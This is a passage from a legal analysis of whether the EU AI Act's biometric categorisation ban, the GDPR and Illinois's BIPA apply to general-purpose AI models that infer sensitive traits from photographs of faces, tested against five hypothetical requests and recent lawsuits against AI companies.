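1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
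2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It sorts people individually.
4. It sorts them by their biometric data.
5. It does so to deduce or infer one of the six traits.

Article 5(1)(g) does not forbid an advertising screen that chooses adverts by the viewer's apparent age and gender, because the screen meets every condition except the last.

The ban covers only systems that categorise people individually, so it leaves out those that judge a whole group without looking at any one person. The Future of Privacy Forum gives "attribute estimation", in which software estimates people's age, gender or ethnicity from features such as face and height, as an example of group analysis that escapes the ban. But the European Commission lists it as an example of individual categorisation, which is banned only if the other conditions are also met. The distinction matters for the campaign firm in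 request E, because a model that labelled each face as left-wing or right-wing would categorise every person even if the firm kept only the totals.

The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets". Recital 30, in the Act's preamble, mentions sorting images by hair or eye colour, which can help the police. The Commission also defends the exception as a way to check that training data represent all groups equally. The campaign firm might argue that its 100,000 profile photographs are a dataset and its guesses are labels. That argument looks weak, because the firm wants the guesses so it can approach particular people. It would also have to show that it had acquired the pictures lawfully.

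### Bodies, clothes and rooms

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images as an example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has nearly the same definition but also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. So under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it in a way that could establish who it shows.

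The AI Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), legislators left it out because the Act also covers systems that use biometric data without identifying anyone. Providers of general models therefore can't easily argue that their models are too bad at matching faces to process biometric data at all. A provider could still try that argument in court, because Recital 14 of the Act ties the term to the GDPR's definition. But the same recital mentions categorisation as something biometric data make possible, so the Commission's reading is probably right.

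A provider probably could not avoid the ban by arguing that a general model does no "specific" processing of faces, since its image encoder handles them like any other object. The Commission's examples of biometric data include facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm when software uses them to infer emotions.

The European Commission says the ban does not cover sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, or by what they do on social media. But tattoos count as part of the body, and the Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce people's religion from their tattoos or faces. So the ban can cover guessing a man's religion from a cross tattooed on his arm, but not from a cross he wears around his neck.

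The contents of a room have even less to do with a person's body, so the ban does not cover most of the inferences that general models are known to make well.

Many photographs show both a face and a headscarf. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the model's guess depended on the face, for instance by covering the headscarf, much as Zhang and colleagues covered objects in their videos. This would take little work for a few hundred pictures, but it would produce a statistical finding about the model, and a provider could still dispute what led to any particular answer.

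### The word "purpose"

Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories" by their biometric data. Article 5(1)(g) forbids such systems when they do this "to deduce or infer" the listed traits. A general model doesn't fit this wording well when it is released, because its provider offers it for writing, programming, reading documents and many other tasks. It can sort people by their faces, but that is not its purpose.

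Whether the ban reaches general models depends on whose purpose counts under Article 3(40), which defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose. Elsewhere, the Act uses "intended purpose" to mean the provider's purpose. If "purpose" means the same here, a general model never becomes a biometric categorisation system unless its provider presents it as one. If the deployer's purpose counts, the model becomes one as soon as a firm uses it to infer people's religion from images of their faces.

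The second reading makes more sense. Article 3(40) uses only the word "purpose", and point (g) bans the use of such systems as well as their sale. On the first reading, a firm could avoid the ban by using a chatbot instead of dedicated software to do the same thing. The European Commission also writes that the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems, and that "use" includes any misuse, foreseeable or not. In its example, an employer who uses an AI system to infer emotions at work breaks the law even if the provider's terms forbid that use.

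A provider's marketing can also establish a system's purpose. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice. A dating app that promised to reveal from a selfie whether someone was gay would likely be banned even if it worked badly, because the ban doesn't require the guesses to be right.

Article 3(40) also has an exception for categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 of the Act gives the example of filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face, which would be useless without the shop. The exception does not apply if a provider adds the feature to get around the Act. The European Commission says it does not cover a social media platform that infers users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages,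 because the inference is not technically necessary. It probably would not cover a chatbot provider either, since a chatbot can work without inferring a stranger's religion.

### What the Commission expects of providers

It is harder to say whether a company breaks the ban by offering a general model that customers could use in forbidden ways. The European Commission says a company places a system on the market when it offers access over the internet or offers the system free of charge as part of its business. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

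In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission writes that providers must not market systems, explicitly including general-purpose ones, that are "reasonably likely" to break Article 5, either by their own behaviour or because people use them directly for a banned practice. It says providers should build in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, and forbid the banned practices in their terms of use. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards. This comes close to the duty to prevent foreseeable misuse that supporters of provider responsibility want.

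The Commission partly qualifies this in the next paragraph. Where a prohibition depends on a very specific purpose, it accepts that providers may have few ways to prevent misuse and may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions on use. A footnote lists biometric categorisation among these prohibitions. Providers should still act if they learn that a particular customer is misusing the system, and in some cases should check that customers respect the restrictions, but they need not monitor everything customers do.

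The Commission's example for this lighter duty is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so a provider often can't know whether a given request is illegal. This reasoning is sound for emotions but much weaker for request C, the question of whether someone in a photograph is gay. The ban on inferring sexual orientation from a face applies everywhere, and the provider's own system receives both the face and the question. The provider may still be unsure whether the request is illegal, for example because the user may be labelling a research dataset. But it can recognise a forbidden question about sexual orientation far more easily than one about mood, so the Commission could reasonably expect more than a clause in the terms of use.

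The Commission also writes that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them does the most damage to other people's freedoms and carries the highest fines. A provider would certainly quote that passage. A provider that forbids such questions and trains its model to decline them is probably safe, even if some users get an answer. If a provider does neither, paragraph 40 suggests that it breaches the ban, but the wording of Article 3(40) suggests that it does not.

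### The amendments of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay some of its rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the definitions of biometric data and biometric categorisation system, or to point (g) of Article 5. But the same amendments added the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material to that article.

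The new bans show how legislators write a rule with general systems in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems intended to produce the material. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material.

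According to Recital 12 of the amending regulation, providers remain free to develop the technical capability. The recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways to detect abuse. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the forbidden result less likely. When people get around them, the provider must respond, but the required response depends partly on how it released the system, for instance as open source.

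The rule about foreseeable outcomes applies "for the purposes of" the two new bans, and point (g) has no equivalent. A provider could therefore argue that legislators revisited Article 5 in 2026, added a foreseeability test for images and chose not to add one for inferences about people. This argument has some force but isn't decisive. The new test limits two bans that would otherwise cover any system able to produce the material, whereas the categorisation ban was already limited by the definition of the systems it covers. The regulation also doesn't contradict the Commission's view that every provider has some responsibility for foreseeable misuse.

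### The five requests

Request A, in which a blind user asks what someone looks like, almost always falls outside the ban. The model can mention skin colour, since the European Commission distinguishes sorting people by skin or eye colour from inferring their race. It can say that a woman is wearing a nun's habit, and even that she is a nun, because a habit is clothing. The ban becomes a concern for a provider only if the model volunteers that someone has, for example, a Jewish face.

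Request B, in which a shop asks whether a customer looks over 18, is outside the ban because age isn't one of the six traits. The shop still has to tell customers that it uses such a system, under the Act's separate transparency provision.

The man who sends request C about his colleague breaks no rule in the Act, because private users are not deployers. The Commission limits this exemption in two ways. A manager who asked the question to decide on a promotion would be acting professionally, and his company would then be the deployer. Criminal activities never count as purely personal, so a blackmailer could not rely on the exemption. The Commission also says that the exemption covers only the private user. The provider keeps its own duties, so the outcome under the AI Act depends on whether a general model that answers such questions counts as a biometric categorisation system.

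Giving the person's name (request D) isn't categorisation. It also doesn't fit the Act's definition of biometric identification well, because a general model has no database of stored faces in the ordinary sense, and a model that reads a name badge isn't using the person's body. In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission also leaves out software that uses a picture's background to work out where it was taken, at least when the software uses no biometric data.

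The campaign firm in request E comes closest to the core of the ban. The Commission's example of a forbidden system infers people's politics from the photographs they upload to a social media platform and sends them targeted messages. The firm is a deployer. If it writes a program that sends each photograph to a general model with the same question and stores the answers, it has arguably built a biometric categorisation system. It breaks the ban whether its labels are 66 percent or 50 percent accurate.

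If the firm cropped out the faces and bodies first, Article 5(1)(g) would no longer apply. This odd result follows from the decision to regulate inferences from the body rather than inferences about the person.

### Traits the Act regulates without banning

Some biometric categorisation is legal but "high-risk", so the provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, test accuracy and arrange for human oversight. The high-risk list includes systems intended to sort people by traits that the GDPR treats as sensitive, unless Article 5 bans them. According to the European Commission, that mainly leaves ethnic origin, health and genetic data. Age and gender aren't sensitive under the GDPR, so systems that estimate them are generally neither banned nor high-risk.

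| Trait a system infers from a face | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, politics, union membership, religion or belief, sex life, sexual orientation | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Ethnic origin, health, genetic data | High-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
| Age, gender | Usually neither |

Race and ethnic origin will be hard to tell apart. The Commission's draft gives the example of airport cameras that sort passengers by presumed ethnic origin, which it treats as high-risk, but a system that sorted the same passengers by race would be illegal. The Commission gives no test for whether a model that labels a face "South Asian" has inferred race or ethnic origin, and a company that gets this wrong could be fined 7 percent of its turnover.

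This uncertainty also affects the bank that wants to guess mortgage applicants' ethnicity to check whether its lending software discriminates. The guesses might be high-risk, banned, or permitted as dataset labelling. The European Commission accepts labelling meant to stop a recruitment algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group. The bank's purpose is similar, so it would have a decent case that its guesses are permitted too.

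The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are clearer about general models than the guidelines on banned practices. A system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use on the high-risk list, but a provider can't avoid the label by being vague. If the provider's terms, instructions and advertising present a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

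A firm that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become its provider. If an insurer used a chatbot to guess from photographs which customers are ill, the insurer would take on the provider's duties, and the company that made the chatbot would no longer have them for that system. Under the 2026 amendments, that company wouldn't have to help the insurer comply if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have good reason to write careful exclusions for high-risk uses, but less reason to make the model refuse them.

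None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind. The Commission's text was a consultation draft, open for comment until June 23 according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

### Guesses as sensitive data under the GDPR

The GDPR is in some ways stricter than the ban on biometric categorisation when it comes to inferences about people, because it is not limited to biometric data. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which cover all the traits in the first two rows of the table. The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly.

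Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing such a name counted as processing sensitive data because a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it, even though nobody had declared one.

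Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which could reveal things like their politics or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Court treated this as processing of sensitive data. The Court added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

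Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act depends on a system's purpose, while Article 9 of the GDPR can apply to a company that had no interest in the sensitive fact. The campaign firm that crops out every face would still be processing data on political opinions under Article 9, even when its labels were wrong.

One exception is explicit consent, which the campaign firm would need from each of the 100,000 strangers in its pictures. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but someone who posts a holiday photograph has not made her political views public by doing so. Political parties may process data on their members and regular contacts under certain conditions, but that doesn't help a firm that buys or collects strangers' pictures.

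This summer the European Parliament and Council gave the bank a better exception by adding an article to the AI Act that lets companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in AI systems. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access to the data, so a bank that sent applicants' photographs to someone else's chatbot to get ethnic labels would probably fail this condition. It would be better off running an open-weight model on its own computers.

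The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so the man in request C may ask and keep the answer to himself. He loses that exemption if he posts the answer on a public website. The Court decided this in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues online.

The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal activities, which gives regulators a way to act against the provider in request C that doesn't depend on the meaning of "biometric categorisation system". When a chatbot writes that a recognisable man is probably gay and the provider stores the conversation, the provider arguably processes data on his sexual orientation without his consent. The provider might reply that it only acts on the user's behalf. This argument may be stronger than the one under the AI Act, but it would cover too much. A stored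 photograph of a man in a wheelchair reveals something about his health, so by the same logic almost no service could accept pictures of people. Solove objects to laws on sensitive data for much the same reason.

The GDPR can also permit an inference that the AI Act bans. Suppose a dating site asks its members for explicit consent to infer their sexual orientation from their faces. The GDPR might allow this, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The European Commission thinks the ban narrows what is lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR and thinks the conflict needs further guidance. The Commission's position seems stronger, because the GDPR's exceptions permit processing but don't require it, so the site can obey both laws by not making the inferences.

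### Enforcement so far

The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This would cover the main chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. National authorities supervise most other deployers, so the campaign firm would answer to its national authority, while its chatbot's provider would answer to the AI Office.

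Member states had to designate national authorities by August 2, 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight entries for 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing several parts of the Act, including the prohibitions, on August 2, 2026.

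In Denmark, one of the quicker countries, the digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU-level case that involves Anthropic and OpenAI but does not concern faces. No authority appears to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(g), against either a general model or a dedicated one. Anyone may complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but the people in the campaign firm's photographs would first have to find out that a model had sorted them.

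## Whether Illinois biometric law reaches general models

The EU's ban on biometric categorisation has not yet led to a published decision, but lawyers have filed thousands of suits under BIPA, the Illinois law that lets people sue companies that scan their bodies without permission. Some of the newest suits are against companies that run chatbots. BIPA regulates the collection of body data and has no rule on inferring traits, so it applies to a general model only if the model extracts protected data from a face while producing an answer.

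### Consent and damages

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, when companies were trying out finger scanners at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. In the Act's opening findings, it noted that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. Legislators were mainly concerned about identity theft.

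The law protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry". It also protects "biometric information", which is information derived from one of these identifiers and used to identify someone. The definition of identifiers excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour, so it covers neither a picture of a woman nor a note that she is about forty and has brown hair.

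Before a company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with consent. These duties also apply to private individuals, whom the law counts as "private entities". State and local agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions are exempt. The exemption for financial institutions comes up again in a suit against Meta.

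BIPA's consent rules do not limit what a company may conclude about a person. A company with a customer's signed consent to scan her face could use the scan to guess her religion, as long as it had named that purpose. It needs no consent under BIPA to guess her religion from a photograph of her bookshelf.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court has held that claimants don't need to show any further harm. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the court held that every scan was a separate violation.

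Suppose an app made face templates from 200 photographs of one woman without asking her. Under the White Castle ruling, she could claim $200,000 for negligence, at $1,000 per photograph, or $1 million for recklessness. In August 2024 the legislature overturned the ruling by limiting claimants to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. She can now claim $1,000 for negligence or $5,000 for recklessness. A federal appeals court held that the limit also applies to suits already pending in 2024, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

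A class action can still lead to very large claims. If an app scanned the faces of a million Illinois users without consent, its operator would face claims of $1 billion to $5 billion.

### Templates made from photographs

Since the law excludes photographs, companies argued early on that it also excluded whatever software computes from them. The leading decision on this argument is *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Someone had taken about eleven photographs of Lindabeth Rivera on an Android phone, which uploaded them to Google Photos. Rivera had no Google Photos account. She alleged that Google made a face template from each picture and used the templates to group pictures of her and to recognise her gender, age, race and location.

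Judge Edmond Chang rejected Google's argument that a face scan counts as a biometric identifier only if the person is physically present. He reasoned that the law's definition doesn't specify how a company must take its measurements. An inked fingerprint and a digital one are both fingerprints, and a scan of face geometry is the same thing whether it comes from a live face or a picture. The law's exclusion for photographs doesn't extend to face templates made from them. Chang added that a company can't avoid the law by converting an identifier into a mathematical representation if that representation can still identify the person.

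Rivera's suit later failed for a different reason. The court found that she had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require, according to Orrick's *Rivera v. Google Bolsters Article III Challenges to Privacy Suits* (2019). But Google went on to pay about $100 million to settle claims over the same feature, according to the law firm Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a newer suit.

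Other judges adopted Chang's view of photographs. Clearview AI, the face-search company, had collected pictures from the internet and recorded facial measurements such as cheekbone shape and the distance between the eyes. An Illinois state court held in 2021 that BIPA covered these records, and a federal judge in Chicago rejected Clearview's photograph defence again in February 2022. Later that year another federal judge wrote that Illinois courts had "uniformly rejected" the defence.

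A provider of a general model therefore has to argue that what the model computes from users' photographs is not a scan of face geometry, or that the computed data couldn't be used to identify anybody. Pointing out that users send it photographs is not enough.

### Data that could identify someone

The most important ruling on identification is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found the faces in each picture, cropped and straightened them, and turned each into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face signature. It compared each signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then immediately deleted the signature.

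A lower court had ruled for Facebook because the company could not practically ask permission from every stranger in every picture. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who have no dealings with the company, even when getting their consent is impractical. This matters for chatbots because the people in users' photographs are often strangers to the provider.

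Zellmer still lost. The judges held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, partly because of what the word "identifier" means and partly because everything on the statute's list can do so. Meta's product manager had testified that nobody could work back from a face signature to a person. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict his age and gender, though Facebook's software had mistaken him for a woman. The judges answered that gender narrows the candidates to about half the population and that adding age doesn't identify anyone either.

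Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, a company can compute numbers from a stranger's face and use them to guess her age and gender, and BIPA doesn't apply as long as the numbers can't show who she is. The court was deciding a case about face recognition, but the same reasoning would exempt guesses about religion, politics or sexual orientation, because these traits also only narrow down who she could be.

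The ruling is open to challenge. The law firm Mintz (2024) thinks the judges were persuaded partly by the evidence that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature. The National Academies' warning about rebuilding faces from templates suggests that this may be possible. Zellmer offered no such evidence, and a claimant with a good expert might do better. The holding that face signatures can't identify people is also odd, because Facebook made them for that purpose. Facebook could link a signature to a name if it had a stored template of that user, but it had no template of Zellmer.

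Illinois courts aren't bound by the Ninth Circuit, either. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), law professor Eric Goldman expected suits to slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling, and saw a risk of conflicting decisions if they didn't. The Illinois Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question since.

### A hash, a filter and a photo album

Four days before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached a similar result in *Martell v. X Corp*. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself to the social network X, which checked it for nudity and other unwanted content with PhotoDNA. This Microsoft program turns each picture into a digital signature, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of other pictures. Martell argued that making a hash of a picture with a face in it required scanning the face.

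Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the suit on two grounds. Martell had given no facts to show that the hash recorded anything about his face in particular, rather than the whole picture. He also hadn't alleged that the hash could identify him. Harjani asked how a business could notify people and get their consent if its scan couldn't identify them. This isn't a strong argument, because a shop can ask a customer to sign a form at the door without knowing who she is. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's refusal to let practical difficulties decide the matter. Inside Privacy nonetheless expected the decision to encourage other courts to read the law narrowly.

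Judges have disagreed about other software that processes faces without recognising anyone. *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action*, by Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, describes four of the five rulings below. Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected* describes the fifth, on face filters in Meta's Messenger apps.

| What the software did | Early ruling |
|---|---|
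| Let shoppers try on glasses or make-up on screen | Dismissed |
| Checked uploaded pictures for nudity (*Martell*) | Dismissed |
| Checked pictures against US passport photo rules | Allowed to continue |
| Detected fever and face masks | Allowed to continue |
| Fitted filters to users' faces in Messenger | Allowed to continue |

In the Messenger case, Meta said that it neither stored face data nor used them to identify anyone. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let the lawsuit by parents and children proceed because users give their names when they set up an account, so Meta could plausibly link a name to a face scan. The scan didn't have to identify anyone by itself if the company already had the user's name.

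The same judge is hearing the largest case of this kind, which concerns Apple's Photos app. The app finds faces in a user's pictures and groups those that seem to show the same person. On June 5, 2026, Rosenstengel allowed about 6.5 million people in Illinois to sue Apple together. According to the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9, she wrote that the app collects numbers that "uniquely identify face images" without attaching a name, but that Apple knows its users' names and email addresses. She thinks the court can decide for everyone at once whether Apple can identify people from the numbers, "alone or in combination with users' personal information".

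Apple replies that its data can't be used to rebuild a face and aren't linked to a name or an Apple account, according to the consumer site Techlicious. If Apple loses, it could owe between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion. 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition* reports that Apple failed to get an immediate appeal. The claimants sued six years ago and still have to prove that Apple broke the law.

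A face recognition company that sells its results is in a weaker position than Apple. In February 2026 a judge let Illinois graduates sue, as a class, a photographer who had used face recognition to find all the pictures of each graduate and offer them for sale (Mealey's, *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer*, 2026).

The phrase "alone or in combination" conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's approach, though both rulings could be right on their facts. The Ninth Circuit considered what a stranger's signature could reveal, while Rosenstengel is considering users whose names the company already has. If her view prevails, a company that knows who its users are will find it much harder to argue that its face data are anonymous.

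### Would a model's own numbers count?

Under either approach, BIPA covers data that could identify someone, even if the company never uses the data that way. Judge Rosenstengel said so in 2020, at an earlier stage of the Apple case, and the Ninth Circuit relied on her decision. So although BIPA regulates collection, its reach depends on the capability to identify a person. A model could be excellent at guessing people's politics without being able to identify them.

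To apply the test to a general model, a court would have to look at the lists of numbers that the model's image encoder makes from patches of a photograph. A typical encoder has no step that detects a face, aligns it or makes a template of it. It encodes a nose the same way it encodes wallpaper. A provider would say that these lists resemble the hash in *Martell*, which was a record of the whole picture.

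A claimant could answer that the patches showing her face carry information about it, since the model could not otherwise describe her. She would then have to show that this information counts as "geometry". As Maatman and colleagues explain, face recognition software in 2008 measured the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Modern networks learn their own numbers, which don't correspond to any particular distance. If a "scan of face geometry" requires measured distances, even most current face recognition falls outside BIPA. In 2018 a federal judge left that question to a jury in an earlier case against Facebook, but the company settled for $650 million before a jury decided it.

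How well the numbers identify people depends on how many candidates there are. With easy pictures, Meta's Perception Encoder, which Marshalkin tested, could usually match one colleague among 50, but it would be useless for finding a stranger in a city. No court seems to have set a number of candidates or an error rate at which data count as able to identify a person. The Ninth Circuit's remark about gender shows only that halving the pool is not enough.

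A claimant would face other difficulties. Marshalkin measured an encoder on its own, and full general models have done much worse when asked in words whether two pictures show the same person. The encoder's numbers may also exist only as long as the model needs them, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether making a face signature and deleting it almost at once is "collecting" it. A provider may keep the photograph longer and could run it through the encoder again at any time. But the ability to make an identifier from a stored photograph can't be enough for a claim, because the legislature excluded photographs and that exclusion would otherwise mean nothing.

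BIPA probably does not cover the numbers the encoder computes from photographs of strangers. The case is closer for account holders who upload photographs of themselves, because the provider may already know their names. An unsympathetic judge could send either question to a jury, and a company facing billions of dollars in claims may settle before trial.

### The suits against AI companies

Three suits concern what AI image tools do with users' pictures of themselves. Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs* describes an early one, brought by users of Lensa, an app that makes stylised portraits from selfies. They accused its maker, Prisma Labs, of extracting their face geometry and training a model on it without a proper notice or release.

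John Adams, an Illinois resident, sued Google in a Cook County court in early 2026 over its Gemini chatbot. He had uploaded a close-up of his face and asked for a professional profile picture, with a suit, tidier hair and less shadow under his eyes. He alleges that Gemini scanned his face to make the edits, and that Google did not get his written consent or tell him how long it would keep the scan. He seeks to represent what may be thousands of other users. Google had not yet responded when Cities 92.9 reported the suit in March.

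In October 2026 Cesar Padilla brought a similar proposed class action over Grok. He had uploaded selfies and asked for images, including a professional headshot, and he claims that Grok "captured biometrics" from the selfies and kept his faceprint, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports that he sued in federal court in Illinois. No court appears to have ruled on whether either chatbot makes a scan of face geometry.

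Adams and Padilla have a somewhat better argument than someone who complains about a model's guess. A model that puts a man in a suit and still produces a recognisable picture of him must have preserved much of what makes his face distinctive. The companies can reply that a photocopier does the same, and that copying a likeness isn't measuring it. Both men also had user accounts or at least direct dealings with the company, so Rosenstengel's point about combining face data with names could help them.

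Meta faces claims about an earlier stage, model training. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes one suit that accuses the company of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photographs to build face recognition for its glasses. If the claimants can prove this, BIPA fits well, because the data's whole purpose would be to recognise people.

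Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has also asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action accusing it of harvesting users' facial data to train AI models. Meta says the claimants can't show that it used their photographs, which may be a serious obstacle for anyone suing over training data. It also says it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA does exempt a financial institution "or an affiliate" that is subject to federal rules on financial privacy, and judges have dismissed suits against universities on this ground because universities handle student loans. If the argument works for Meta, other technology companies with a payments business could try it too, and the law could end up exempting some of the companies with the most photographs.

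Claimants have brought the same kind of suit over voices. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators accuses Google of extracting voiceprints from thousands of hours of their recordings to build its models. The group has filed related suits against other companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

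A different kind of complaint, against Anthropic, concerns identity checks on account holders rather than what Claude infers from a picture. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company changed its privacy policy to require some Claude users to submit a scan of an identity document and a selfie. In November, Sostav.ru's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026) reported an accusation that Anthropic had obtained photographs and face geometry without telling people how long it would keep them. This complaint is much closer to the cases that claimants usually win at an early stage. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a suit against Onfido, an identity-checking company whose software compared a faceprint from a customer's document with one from a photograph. A bank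 or a dating site that checked its customers in this way would face the same claim even if it ran no AI model of its own.

In all of these suits, the claimants object that a company took their face data or used it for training. They would have the same complaint if the model had never inferred anything about anyone.

### From the blind user to the campaign firm

When a blind user sends a photograph and asks what the person looks like (request A), the answer consists of physical descriptions, which the legislature excluded from BIPA's definition of biometric identifiers. That leaves only the encoder's numbers to sue over. If a court decided that those numbers were biometric identifiers, the provider would need a signed release from the person in the picture before the model could describe her. The Ninth Circuit has already refused to accept that kind of impracticality as a defence. The ruling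 would also apply to every other request with a face in it, because the encoder produces the same numbers whatever the user asks. BIPA therefore has no way to forbid request C, which asks whether someone is gay, while allowing request A.

A shop that uses a model to check whether customers look over 18 (request B) could at least ask them to sign a consent form at the till. It probably doesn't need to, since an age doesn't identify anyone and most age estimators are poor at matching faces. But the ruling on fever and mask detection shows that a court might not dismiss a suit early. If the shop had checked 2,000 customers in Illinois without consent, it would face a $2 million negligence claim, so it has a strong reason to keep checking driving licences instead.

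The man who asks about his colleague's sexual orientation (request C) is a "private entity" under BIPA, which, unlike the EU's laws, has no exemption for personal activities. He still doesn't violate it, because he holds only a photograph, which the law excludes, and a guess, which doesn't identify anyone. The provider is in much the same position. The colleague has no claim under BIPA, even if the model was right and the man tells the whole office. If the man had used face recognition software to find the colleague's dating profile, the company that made the template might owe the colleague $1,000, even if the search found nothing.

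BIPA has some force only for request D, which asks for the person's name. If a model names someone from her face alone, that is good evidence that the numbers it computed could identify her. This would mostly help celebrities, whom models recognise best. If the model reads the name off a badge, no face data are involved. Training a model to refuse such requests might not protect the provider, because the model would still compute the same numbers. But the Texas statute ties its consent rule to the purpose of identifying someone, so a provider whose model refuses has a better defence there.

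The campaign firm that sorts 100,000 profile photographs by presumed politics (request E) could face large claims if BIPA applied. Illinois has about 3.7 percent of the US population, so if the photographs came from all over the country, around 3,700 of the people in them would live there. Their claims would total between $3.7 million and $18.5 million, for a job that costs about $130 on a small model. The firm may also hold a name for each profile, so the reasoning in the Apple case could be used against it. But it has only sent photographs to a general model and stored the word "liberal" or "conservative" next to each, and a political label isn't a scan. The claimants would first have to win the argument about the encoder's numbers, then show that the firm, and not just the provider, had obtained them.

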